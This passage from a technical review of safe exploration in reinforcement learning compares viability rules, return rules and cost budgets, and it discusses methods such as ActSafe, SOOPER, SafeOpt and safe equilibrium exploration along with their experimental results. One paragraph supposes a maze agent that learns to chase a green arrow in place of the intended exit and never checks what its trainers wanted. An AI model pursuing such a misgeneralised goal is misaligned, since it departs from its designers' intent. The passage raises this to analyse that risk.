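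A plan for returning to a known safe set can also be evidence that a state is viable, meaning that the agent can avoid failure from there. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) describes a controller that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead and accepts a plan only if it ends in a known safe set. The agent may never carry out the end of the plan, but having the full plan guarantees that a safe action will be available at every later step.

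### How much of the boundary an agent has to learn

An agent with a particular task may not need to know the whole viable set. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) considers an agent that should follow a given policy π where that is viable and otherwise take the nearest viable action. The paper examines which errors in a learned constraint would change what this agent does.

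They answer that the constraint must permit the viable action nearest to π(s) and exclude every unviable action that is at least as close. They call these excluded actions the critical set, using "critical" in a narrower sense than *Viability of Future Actions* does. Whatever else the constraint permits or excludes does not affect the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the cart is at (−8, 8), where the actions −2, −1 and 0 are viable. If π always accelerates by 2, the nearest viable action is 0, and the agent has to learn that 1 and 2 are unviable. If π never changes the velocity, it already picks 0, so the agent has nothing to learn in this state. A constraint that wrongly permits 1 and 2 then does no harm.

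The agent can therefore learn by following π and correcting the constraint whenever it turns out to be wrong. Massiani and colleagues tried this on the simulated spaceship, with a thrust that varied linearly with the ship's position. The agent took 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in the fifteenth of 20 runs. The learned constraint left out 43% of the viable set, yet the agent's actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the available range on average and 10% at most. When π chose actions at random, every part of the boundary mattered, and the learned constraint included nearly all of the viable set.

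Four failures in 196 samples is about 2%, compared with 8% for Heim and colleagues. The experiments had different starting estimates and thrust limits, so the difference can't all be attributed to the change in exploration. The result also applies to a fixed policy, whereas a reinforcement learner keeps changing its policy. The critical set changes with the policy, so an error that was harmless before an update may cause a crash after it.

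### Whether to require a way back

On the cart, the agent has a safe way back from every viable state, so both rules permit the same states. Heim and colleagues note that the two sets often coincide in practice. The sets differ in their example of a walking robot that can stay on its feet indefinitely but can't reach its target because obstacles block the path.

Disturbances can make the returnable and viable sets differ when they would otherwise be equal. If a worst-case disturbance of −1, 0 or 1 acts on the cart, the agent cannot guarantee a return to (0, 0), because whatever velocity it aims for, some disturbance will make the actual velocity nonzero. No state outside the seed is then returnable, although 457 states are viable. If the seed instead contains the 121 viable states with a speed of at most 1, the agent can brake into it from all 457. A return rule for a disturbed system therefore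 needs a seed large enough for the agent to reach despite the disturbance.

The rule also needn't require the agent to return to its starting point. Prajapat and colleagues allow a safe path to end in a different safe set from the one where it began. If the spaceship's designer already knew that state 3 was safe and included it in the seed, this rule would also let the ship sink to it. The disagreement is therefore about one-way steps into states that the agent does not yet know to be safe.

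For such steps, a return rule requires less evidence. An agent needs to know only one finite path from a state to familiar states to certify that the state is returnable. To certify that a state is viable without such a path, it needs a model that it can trust indefinitely in a region where it may never have taken a measurement. The quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues had an overly optimistic model after 10 seconds and stayed safe by retreating, which may not be possible after a one-way step.

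A one-way step can also stop an agent from learning more, as it did when Moldovan and Abbeel's unconstrained rover got stuck in a crater. How much this matters depends on the agent's purpose. An agent that has to map an area loses access to everything it left behind, but an agent with a single task may not need it. Massiani's agent did without 43% of the viable set, which suggests as much. A supporter of viability could add a penalty for lost opportunities to the reward, so that the agent puts off a one-way step until it has learned what it needs. But the agent would have to recognize the step as one-way beforehand, which requires much the same knowledge of the dynamics as a return rule does.

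Resets can remove the disagreement. If somebody can put the agent back in the seed from any state that satisfies the constraint, every such state is both returnable and viable. This includes (0, 10) on the cart, provided the person lifts the cart off the track in time. If resets are possible only when the agent has come to rest, it must be able to stop safely, which is close to what Berkenkamp and colleagues require. A reset after a crash, as in the simulations of Heim and colleagues, allows learning to continue but doesn't undo the damage. None of these resets is available for a rover on Mars.

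The experiments on viability do not settle the question, because they hardly test one-way steps. The quadrotor in vertical flight is much like the cart, except that it moves up and down, and it can return from anywhere in its safe set. The continuous spaceship can climb from every viable position except the point where full thrust exactly balances gravity. On the other side of the debate, Turchetta and colleagues removed the return rule from one of their rovers, but they judged it by how much ground it covered, and getting stuck is bound to lower that score.

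Supporters of viability would have to show that an agent can take an irreversible step into unfamiliar states and stay safe there, using only what it learned before the step. If supporters of return want to defend their stricter rule, they would have to show that it reduces performance only slightly on tasks where the agent must take such a step to reach the goal.

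## Third view, that limits belong on policies and not on states

The rules about return and viability both sort states into permitted and forbidden ones. On a third view, the designer should instead limit the total harm a policy does on average. The agent may then enter any state, provided the policy stays within that limit.

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. The designer supplies a cost function c alongside the reward r, and a budget b for each episode, meaning one run of the task from start to reset. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

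maximize E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to J(π) = E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

where E is the average over all the chance involved. If c is 1 when g(s) < h and 0 otherwise, J(π) is the expected number of steps the agent spends outside the constraint set C.

Suppose a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, a fall has a cost of 1, and the budget b is 0.1. A policy under which the robot falls in one episode in ten is then acceptable, although no rule about certified states would allow it. If b is 0, the robot must never fall, and the budget becomes an ordinary state constraint.

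### What an average leaves open

An expected cost does not show how the harm is distributed. A robot that spends ten steps on the ground in one of every hundred episodes has the same expected cost as one that spends a single step there in one of every ten.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) compares a budget on expected cost with a limit on the chance of any violation during an episode. Every episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so this chance can't exceed the expected cost, and a budget of 0.1 keeps it to 10% or less. But a policy can meet the 10% limit and still exceed the budget. For example, a robot that falls in 5% of episodes and stays on the ground for 100 steps each time has an expected cost of 5.

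Many methods also discount the cost, multiplying it by γᵗ at step t for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. According to a formula from Mestres and colleagues, a discounted budget meant to keep the chance of a violation below 5% over 500 steps would then guarantee only that it is below about 150%, which is no limit, since a probability can't exceed 100%. They also show how to tighten the budget to compensate.

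### Why use a budget

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. An alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The designer can't tell before training which will happen. Mestres and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated humanoid that had to squat without dropping too low. A penalty with a well-chosen weight worked about as well as a constraint, but the right weight depended heavily on the task.

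Ray and colleagues also reject the return rule as a general definition of safety, because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

Noise is another reason to put limits on policies. If Gaussian noise acts on the cart's velocity, no state is robustly viable, because at every step there is a tiny chance that the noise throws the cart through a wall, even from rest in the middle of the track. A designer who wants a state set has to ignore disturbances beyond some size, whereas setting a budget means stating explicitly how much failure is acceptable.

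Some limits also apply to a whole journey. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. This argument is weaker because adding the remaining charge to the state turns the limit into an ordinary threshold.

Scale is a stronger practical reason to put limits on policies. Nobody can list all the safe states of a robot that relies on camera images, but a program can estimate a policy's expected cost from sample runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of budgets partly to expected cost having the same form as expected reward. The same tools can therefore estimate both.

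A budget by itself does not make learning safe, however. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around hazards, and trained several algorithms on 18 of them. The table gives average results relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the costs:

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over budget | Cost per step over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
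| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with adaptive penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two algorithms with adaptive penalties, which rise while the cost is over budget, ended close to the budget. They earned at most a third of PPO's reward and still incurred about a quarter of its cost during training. CPO was designed to respect the constraint at every update, but it often went over budget.

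### Growing a set of safe policies

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, require every policy that the agent runs while learning to stay within the budget. Their agent does not know the dynamics f. It starts with a seed of policies known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator. After n episodes, a Gaussian process gives the set Mₙ of all models that still fit the data, and the agent judges each policy by the worst of them:

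Worstₙ(π) = the highest expected cost of π under any model in Mₙ

A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

Worstₙ(π′) + Gap(π, π′) ≤ b

Gap(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much the cost of π can exceed the cost of π′, calculated from the differences between their actions. The rule has the same structure as Certified(S), with policies in place of states and Gap in place of L · d(s, s′).

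This bound is extremely cautious. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a step costs at most 1 and b is 25. Even starting from a policy with no cost, the bound certifies only policies whose actions could shift the next state by an average of at most 1/40,000 of the noise's standard deviation. The practical version of ActSafe drops Gap and accepts any policy whose worst cost under the current models is within the budget. It applies this test as it searches for the next policy, without ever listing the safe ones.

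In the first phase, the agent runs the safe policy that visits the states and actions where its model is most uncertain. The new data rule out some models, so the worst-case costs fall and more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, the agent maximizes reward.

For the idealized version, As and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every episode's policy meets the budget. They also prove that the agent eventually comes within ε of the best reward available in the set it could reach if it knew the dynamics to accuracy ε. They assume Gaussian noise, Lipschitz dynamics and costs, and dynamics as smooth as the kernel requires. Their bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

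In two small tests with Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. The first used a pendulum, with a budget of zero and a cost for spinning faster than 6 radians per second. This is a state constraint with g = 6 − |ω|, where ω is the angular velocity, and h = 0. The second used a pole on a cart, with a budget of 0.75. A version of ActSafe that used only the average model broke the limits but earned more reward.

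The larger tests used camera images and neural networks in Safety Gym, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe exceeded the budget much less than three other algorithms, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. But every algorithm first had 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, in which violations did not count, because an untrained network can't predict which steps are safe. The guarantee doesn't cover those steps, so an agent on a real robot would need to get its initial data another way.

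Staying within the limits also helped exploration in one task, swinging up a pole with a sparse reward. ActSafe learned the task after a million steps of exploration. OPAX, which explores in a similar way but without safety limits, failed after a million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million. OPAX had more states to explore, many of them irrelevant to a safe solution.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

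Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a single cautious policy, which they call the prior. It may be poor at the task. Before each step, their program, SOOPER, adds up the cost so far in the episode and a cautious estimate Q of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the prior. The agent may take the action only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) < b

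Otherwise the prior chooses the action. Q includes a penalty for model uncertainty, so the agent can act on its own more often as the model improves.

The agent practises in a learned simulation. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover only if it can do better than the prior. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes it explore while it learns the task, without a separate first phase. Wendl and colleagues prove that the policies stay within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that the average loss of reward compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero.

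The proof relies on assumptions similar to those of ActSafe, and on the strong assumption that, from every state, following the prior incurs no more cost than following the best safe policy. This must hold even in states that the prior would never visit by itself, where perhaps nobody has tested it.

SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the prior. Its reward was about as high as, or higher than, that of any other method that also met the constraint. The team then trained a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the average reward was roughly double the prior's, and the average cost stayed within the budget. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little to the total. The results therefore show that the car kept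 its average harm low, but not that it never touched a tyre.

In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues also tried a hand-written backup policy that only braked. It kept the robot within the budget too, but the agent learned more slowly than with a prior that also headed for the goal.

### Which states a safe policy may visit

On the cart, let leaving the track cost 1 and end the episode, and let b be 0.1. A policy could stay at rest in nine episodes out of ten, and in the tenth accelerate through (0, 10) and (10, 12) and off the track. Its expected cost is exactly 0.1, so it is safe. By varying the run in the tenth episode, safe policies can visit all 785 safely reachable states, including the 296 from which the cart is bound to crash, as well as positions beyond the walls.

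The budget limits only how often this happens. If episodes last long enough for every doomed cart to crash,

Pr(the agent enters MustFail(F) during an episode) ≤ b

whereas a rule based on viability makes this probability zero. Short episodes weaken even the budget. From (0, 10), the cart leaves the track on the third step, so an episode that ends after two costs nothing.

Whether SOOPER permits an action also depends on the cost incurred earlier in the episode. Suppose b is 25, the estimated future cost is 12 and there is no discount. An agent that has incurred a cost of 10 may take the action, but one that has incurred 14 in the same episode must take the prior policy's action instead, even if it is in the same state. A phase plane would need a third axis for the cost so far to show which states are permitted.

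Discounting also makes the permission depend on time. With γ = 0.99, b = 1 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the future cost cannot exceed 100. After 459 steps without any cost, γᵗ is below 0.01, so an agent with an accurate model may take any action, including one that leads to a crash.

A designer can choose costs that bring the two approaches closer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) derives conditions under which every state with a low enough expected total cost also satisfies the state constraint. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability constraints on particular states to future work. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that some researchers use limits that apply at every step for the most safety-critical applications, such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

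### What kind of exploration this makes safe

OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) describes the aim as a car that learns not to crash without having to crash first. This could refer to two kinds of exploration. Within an episode, a car might brake gently on a wet road to test its grip before the next bend. The ordinary reward already encourages this braking because the information helps in the same episode. Across episodes, the training algorithm makes the car try unfamiliar manoeuvres so that it drives better later, even if it drives worse now. Designers have to add this second kind deliberately, as in ActSafe, which seeks out uncertainty.

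This distinction affects what safe exploration research can claim to achieve. If the aim is to prevent accidental mistakes, researchers have to say whose mistakes they mean. Avoiding failures that the agent itself would not want is a matter of competence, while avoiding every failure that its engineers did not intend would cover most of AI safety. The research can be described more narrowly as making exploration across episodes less harmful, which does not make the agent find out whether it has learned the right goal. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and learns to look for the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow elsewhere, it may explore efficiently and hit no walls, but it has no reason to test whether its trainers wanted it to find the exit instead.

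The distinction may not last, because people learn without episodes and future agents may too. All exploration would then happen in one continuous lifetime, and the whole problem could reasonably be called safe exploration. But which exploration the training process rewards would still matter, since an agent has no incentive to do the rest. SOOPER's guarantee depends on episodes, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem.

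Accidents also have no sharp boundary. A robot arm should not crash into a table, but it should also avoid movements that wear out its joints. A cost function can give these harms different weights. At present, agents often learn not to hit walls by hitting them a huge number of times, so any method that learns from less data is likely to make exploration safer.

### Harms that nobody has written down

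Neither a budget nor a state threshold covers a harm that is missing from c or g. For example, the easier version of Safety Gym's navigation task has a vase in the room, but hitting it adds no cost. An agent can knock it over in every episode and stay within a budget of zero. If the designer derived g from the same costs, states with a toppled vase would also satisfy g(s) ≥ h, and an agent could certify them as safe.

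Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that an agent could learn costs from human judgements, as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture that prohibitions would transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Learning and reusing costs would reduce the work of writing c by hand, but a learned cost can still miss harms that the human judges did not think of or could not see. Somebody must also choose the budget, which Safety Gym leaves to the designer.

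A return rule can rule out some harms the designer didn't list. If every state in the seed has an intact vase and the robot can't repair a broken one, no state with a broken vase is returnable, even though g does not mention vases. This works only if the state includes the vase's condition, so the designer still has to decide what the state should include.

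## How far the safe set can grow from data gathered inside it

Whichever limit a designer chooses, a learning agent starts with a small safe set and has to enlarge it using measurements from inside that set. It also needs an assumption about states it has not visited, because a function could match every measurement and still fall below h everywhere outside the set.

For unknown dynamics f, Yang and colleagues consider the actions just outside the largest region that the agent can certify with its current model. These actions stay forbidden because some possible outcome leads out of any region the agent could certify. The agent cannot try a forbidden action to rule out such an outcome, so it needs evidence from similar permitted actions.

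### What the Lipschitz constant allows

If L is 0.5 per metre, a lower bound on g that is 1 above the threshold h certifies every state within 2 metres. As the agent approaches a ditch, g falls towards h and the certified distance shrinks. The agent can certify ground up to the near edge, but it cannot certify safe ground on the far side unless there is a way around the ditch.

If L is correct, the agent cannot certify a state across a ditch, however narrow the ditch is. If it could, it could also certify every state on the straight line from the measured state to that one, because those states are nearer to the measured state. Some of them lie in the ditch and are unsafe, so a correct L rules out certifying them.

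A row of five cells, one metre apart, shows what happens when the assumed L is wrong. Let h = 0 and let the true values of g in cells 0 to 4 be 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The true L is then 0.5, and cells 3 and 4 are unsafe. The agent starts in cell 0 and measures g without error.

| Assumed L | Distance certified from cell 0 | New cells certified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 m | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Includes two unsafe cells |
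| 0.5 | 2 m | 1, 2 | Finds every safe cell |
| 1 | 1 m | 1 | Misses cell 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 m | None | Never leaves cell 0 |

With L = 1, a measurement of 0.5 in cell 1 certifies another half metre, which is not enough to reach cell 2. If the agent could stop anywhere, it would go on to 1.5 metres, then 1.75, and so on, getting arbitrarily close to 2 metres. An L that is too high can therefore stop exploration on a grid, while it only slows exploration in a continuous space with exact measurements.

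An L that is too low can lead the agent into an unsafe state, though the data sometimes reveal the mistake in time. Here the values in cells 0 and 1 differ by 0.5 over one metre, which contradicts L = 0.25 before the agent reaches cell 3. But if the ground became steep only beyond the last measured cell, the agent would have no warning.

In some problems, L follows from what g measures. If g is the distance to the nearest obstacle, moving one metre changes it by at most one metre, so L is 1 regardless of where the obstacles are. The steepness of unfamiliar terrain has no such limit.

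### Alternating between the zone and the model

Yang and colleagues apply the Lipschitz assumption to f instead of g. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration, starts with an uncertain model that gives a set Next(s, a) of possible next states for each state s and action a. This set must include the true next state, f(s, a).

A feasible zone Z is a set of state-action pairs that the agent can use without ever having to leave it. Every pair (s, a) in Z must meet two conditions:

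g(s) ≥ h

every s′ in Next(s, a) has some action a′ with (s′, a′) in Z

The union of all feasible zones is also a feasible zone, so each uncertain model has a largest one. This is the robust form of viability, and it specifies the permitted actions as well as the states.

To find the largest zone, the program gives each pair a danger score G(s, a) = γᴺ. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and N is the number of steps until the constraint fails if the agent acts as well as possible and every uncertain outcome is the worst one. If failure never comes, G is 0. The score is 1 for a state that already violates the constraint. For any other state it satisfies

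G(s, a) = γ · max over s′ in Next(s, a) of min over a′ of G(s′, a′)

The largest feasible zone contains the pairs with a score of 0. Because γ is below 1, this equation, unlike the one for V(s), has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

The agent then collects data throughout the zone and rules out as many possible next states as it can. Inside the zone it can try every pair, so each pair's list of possible next states shrinks to the true one. Outside the zone, it rules out a next state s′ for the pair (s, a) if no function with Lipschitz constant L both maps (s, a) to s′ and agrees with the remaining lists at every other pair. Yang and colleagues call the result the least uncertain model.

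The two steps alternate:

Zₖ = the largest feasible zone under Nextₖ₋₁

Nextₖ = the least uncertain model after collecting data in Zₖ

A more certain model never makes the largest zone smaller, and a larger zone never makes the model less certain, so on a finite grid the process has to stop. At that point, the zone is the largest that the model allows, and more data from the zone can't improve the model. Yang and colleagues call this pair of zone and model the equilibrium of safe exploration. If the largest zone has separate parts, they expect exploration to find only the part where it began.

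### The step that takes too long to do exactly

Removing every impossible outcome outside the zone is difficult because the outcomes of different state-action pairs must be consistent with one another. Yang and colleagues draw a graph with one point for each triple (s, a, s′), where s′ is a candidate outcome of taking a in s. They join two points if they belong to different state-action pairs and the distance between their outcomes is at most L times the distance between the pairs. A candidate for f is then a clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another, with one point for each state-action pair. An outcome is impossible exactly when its point belongs to no clique that covers all the pairs.

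Finding cliques of a given size is NP-hard, and Yang and colleagues know of no fast method for graphs of this kind. Their program therefore uses a simpler test, which removes an outcome if some other state-action pair has no remaining outcome joined to it. The program repeats this test until it finds nothing more to remove.

This test fails to rule out some impossible outcomes. Suppose three state-action pairs A, B and C are each at distance 1 from the others, and L is 1. Each pair has its true outcome and two doubtful ones. The six doubtful outcomes lie far from the true ones, at the corners of a hexagon with sides of length 1, and belong, in order around the hexagon, to A, B, C, A, B and C. Each corner is within distance 1 of its two neighbours, which belong to the other two pairs, so the test keeps all six. But no three corners are all within distance 1 of each other, so no candidate for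 f can include any of them.

The mistake doesn't compromise safety, because a leftover outcome makes the model more cautious than necessary and the zone can only come out too small. The simpler test is still slow. Its worst-case running time grows with N³M³, where N is the number of state-action pairs and M is the maximum number of outcomes for each. The cart on its 41-position track has 6,355 pairs, with up to 13 outcomes each if the initial uncertainty has a radius of 2, so N³M³ is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴.

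### A cart, a pendulum and a unicycle

In the cart experiment, the agent knew the dynamics exactly only for states within 2 units of being at rest in the middle and actions from −1 to 1. Elsewhere, the model allowed any next state within 2 units of the true outcome. With the true Lipschitz constant of √3 (about 1.73), exploration stopped after eight iterations, and the agent had found all of the largest zone without violating the constraint.

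By the cart's equations, that zone contains 2,499 state-action pairs and the agent can certify 21 of them at the start. The percentages that Yang and colleagues report for larger values of L then correspond to these counts:

| L | Iterations | Pairs in the final zone | Share of the largest zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 2,499 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 2,499 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 27 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 21 | 0.84% |

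The agent added everything to its starting zone when L was 1.90, but only six pairs when L was 2.00 and none when L was 2.50. The grid is probably the reason for the sharp drop between 1.90 and 2.00. If the agent knows where one pair leads, any L below 2 rules out outcomes two squares from the known one for a pair one unit away, but an L of exactly 2 leaves those outcomes possible.

Rounding L down is also risky. If position changes by 1, velocity by 2 and the action by 1, the next state changes by exactly √3 times as much. A program that used 1.73 for L would therefore rule out some outcomes that can occur.

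The starting knowledge mattered as much as L. When the agent knew the dynamics only at rest in the middle with no change of velocity, it never got beyond that single pair. When it knew them within 1 unit of that pair, it found 11 pairs, and within 2 units it found all 2,499. The initial uncertainty elsewhere mattered much less. Even when the lists of possible outcomes extended 10 units from the true outcome, the agent found the whole zone in 11 iterations.

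The agent achieved this with an incomplete model. At the end of the main experiment, it knew every outcome inside the zone exactly, but its model still had an average of 5.6 false outcomes per pair outside the zone.

The second task was a pendulum that had to stay within half a radian of its lowest point and below 2 radians per second. Exploration stopped after 14 iterations with 52.05% of the largest zone. Yang and colleagues suggest that data from inside the zone may not be enough to certify the rest, or that the simplified test may have left too many outcomes in the model. They did not separate the two explanations, so it is unclear how much a better algorithm could gain. In this task, increasing the radius of the initial uncertainty from 3 to 4 reduced the share to 10.10%, and raising L from 3 to 4 reduced it to 8.55%.

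In the third task, a unicycle driving at constant speed had to steer around a rectangular obstacle. The agent knew no part of the dynamics exactly. Its zone began at the edge of the map furthest from the obstacle, with the unicycle driving away from the obstacle, and spread back towards it. After ten iterations, the zone contained 95.78% of the largest zone. The slice for a heading straight to the right was already complete, so a picture of that slice alone would not show the missing 4%.

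These results depend on being able to start the system in any state. A cart that always started at rest could collect data from at most 489 of the 621 viable states, and the experiments don't show how much of the zone could be certified from that data.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a designer who does not know L should start with a value that is too high and lower it until the zone is large enough to be useful, but never below the true value. However, the zone keeps growing after L falls below the true value, so the designer cannot tell from its size when to stop. They also suggest estimating L from recorded data by repeatedly drawing batches of random pairs of transitions, recording the steepest change in each batch, and fitting a distribution to these maxima to estimate their upper limit. This requires data collected before exploration starts, and the estimate can still be too low if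 the data do not include the steepest region.

### Known dynamics in a continuous space

If f is known, only g has to be smooth. Prajapat and colleagues use this for vehicles with nonlinear dynamics and avoid a grid altogether. As in SafeMDP, a Gaussian process supplies the bounds l(s) and u(s) on g. The agent looks for any state that it can reach and return from through states with l(s) ≥ h, and where

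u(s) − l(s) ≥ ε

It measures g there, updates the bounds, and repeats until no such state is left. It does not need to look for the most uncertain state, which may be hard to reach.

The number of measurements n is limited because each one has to be informative. The squared widths of the intervals at the measured states add up to at most C·βₙγₙ, the same three quantities as in SafeMDP's bound. Every squared width is at least ε², so

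n · ε² ≤ C · βₙγₙ

For common kernels the right-hand side grows more slowly than n, so the process has to end. Unlike the bound of Prajapat and colleagues, SafeMDP's bound also contains the number of states it can explore, which rises as the grid becomes finer.

When the agent stops, it has certified every state that it could reach and return from while keeping g at least ε above the threshold h. If it had missed such a state, the route there would leave the certified region at some point where the lower bound on g equals h and the upper bound is at least h + ε. The interval there would be at least ε wide, so the agent would have measured there instead of stopping. Measurements at the edge are therefore enough, and the agent can ignore most of the interior.

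It assumes the agent can get arbitrarily close to the edge and come back, which excludes systems such as the pendulum that turns only one way. The agent both stays safe and completes its exploration with probability at least 1 − p, for a chosen p.

If L is known too, the agent can certify states a little beyond the region where l(s) ≥ h, and needs to measure only in that extra strip. The full algorithm, SageMPC, also plans the next measurement from the agent's current position instead of sending it back first. Each plan still ends in a known safe set, so the agent can always finish safely. In 40 simulated runs with a robot that could turn on the spot, every version explored everything it could and had no violations. Planning from the current position made exploration faster, and using L made it faster still.

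The team then simulated a car that had to reach a goal among unknown obstacles. The car was safe whenever it had stopped on certified ground, so it only needed room to brake to return to safety. It never violated the constraint on any map. It reached the goal on a cluttered map. On a map with one large obstacle, it had to explore almost everything and used 146 measurements to find a way around. On a third map, the goal itself was unsafe, and the car drove to the best place it could safely reach.

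These runs did not test the guarantee itself, which requires

√βₙ = B + 4σ√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/p))

where σ describes the noise and B is a bound on the roughness of g. In the simulations, Prajapat and colleagues set βₙ to 3, so the intervals extended about 1.7 standard deviations on either side. They also drew the obstacle maps at random from a Gaussian process, so g was the sort of function that the method expects.

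### When the smoothness bound is wrong

The bound B is harder to choose than L. A kernel k defines a family of functions, which mathematicians call its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and gives each function in it a norm that measures its roughness. One can picture such a function as a sum of bumps k(·, xᵢ) with heights αᵢ. Its norm is

‖g‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

A single bump of height 3 has norm 3 if k(x, x) = 1. Adding a second bump of height 4, far from the first, raises the norm to 5. An agent that has taken no measurements near the second bump cannot detect it from its data. The norm bound B is therefore an assumption about unvisited states, as L is, but B applies to the whole function at once.

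Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens when B is wrong. They used SafeOpt, the 2015 method by Sui and colleagues that SafeMDP builds on. SafeOpt searches for the best input to an unknown function while testing only inputs it classifies as safe. They ran it 10,000 times on one function with norm 10, with L set slightly cautiously.

| How the width of the intervals was set | Runs with an unsafe test |
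|---|---|
| From the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| From a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Fixed at 2 standard deviations | 2,862 |

The permitted chance of failure was 1%, or about 100 runs. With a norm of 2.5, the learner failed 13 times as often as permitted. The last row matters for many experiments on learned safe sets because researchers commonly replace the theoretical width with a fixed factor of about 2.

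In another test with 100 random functions, the interval of 2 standard deviations failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average. This rate varied enormously between functions, so the failure rates in the table may not be typical.

Setting B very high doesn't solve the problem, because the intervals may become too wide for the learner to certify anything new. Fiedler and colleagues also reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that could be used to derive a value for B from ordinary engineering knowledge. Some can give lower bounds on the norm, but safety requires an upper bound.

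They propose to leave the Gaussian process out of the safety test. Suppose the noise in a measurement is never larger than E. If the learner measures y at x, it may add every input x′ with

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and the function can't fall by more than L · d(x, x′) between x and x′. So x′ is certainly safe, not just safe with high probability. The learner uses the Gaussian process only to choose where to measure next, so if the Gaussian process is wrong, the learner wastes measurements but stays safe.

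With this rule, the proof that SafeOpt eventually explores enough no longer applies, although Fiedler and colleagues report good experimental results. The rule also uses each measurement separately, so repeating one helps only when noise pushes the reading up. The rule still needs a correct L. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L during exploration, because the learner would need to know which measurements are safe before it could estimate L.

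Other researchers have kept B and tried to estimate it from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) proposed. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculate their norms, and use the largest norm, or one close to it, as B. Sixty-four random functions are sufficient for the estimate to be high enough with probability 0.9, at 99% confidence. They used the method to tune controllers in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum.

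The proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. This assumption removes the need to know the true norm, but nobody can check it from inside the safe set. If the true function has a hidden bump much taller than those the program tends to generate, the estimate will be too low. The intervals would then be too narrow. The certified distances would also be too long, because Tokmak and colleagues use B in place of L to decide how far a measurement certifies.

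Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, restate the case for relying on L. They argue that SafeOpt-type methods can't be made safe in practice while their safety depends on a bound on the norm. Engineers can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, though they have to judge in each case whether that value is reliable. This is a good reason to prefer L where such knowledge exists, but without it, as on unexplored terrain, L is as much a guess as the norm bound.

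### Growing the set without a Gaussian process

Murali and colleagues bring the reliance on L back to agents that have to travel between states. They compare their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, with SNO-MDP, which Wachi and Sui published in 2020. SNO-MDP first explores to find safe states and then looks for reward within them, using Gaussian processes for both g and the reward. CoLSafe-MDP follows the same two phases but estimates g at a cell by averaging the measurements within a distance λ of it. At those places, g differs from its value at the cell by at most Lλ, so the error of the estimate is at most

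Lλ + a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate

with a probability chosen in advance. The guarantee needs L and a limit on the noise, but not B.

Averaging also makes the program fast, because a new measurement changes only a few running sums for each cell within λ of it. The computation time per measurement therefore stays constant, whereas the time for a Gaussian process update grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

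However, the term Lλ doesn't shrink as the agent takes more measurements. In the experiments L was 0.08 and λ was 1. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, the agent can certify a cell from its neighbour only when the neighbour's estimate is at least 0.16 above the threshold, with 0.08 for the error and 0.08 for the step. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that the agent expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations.

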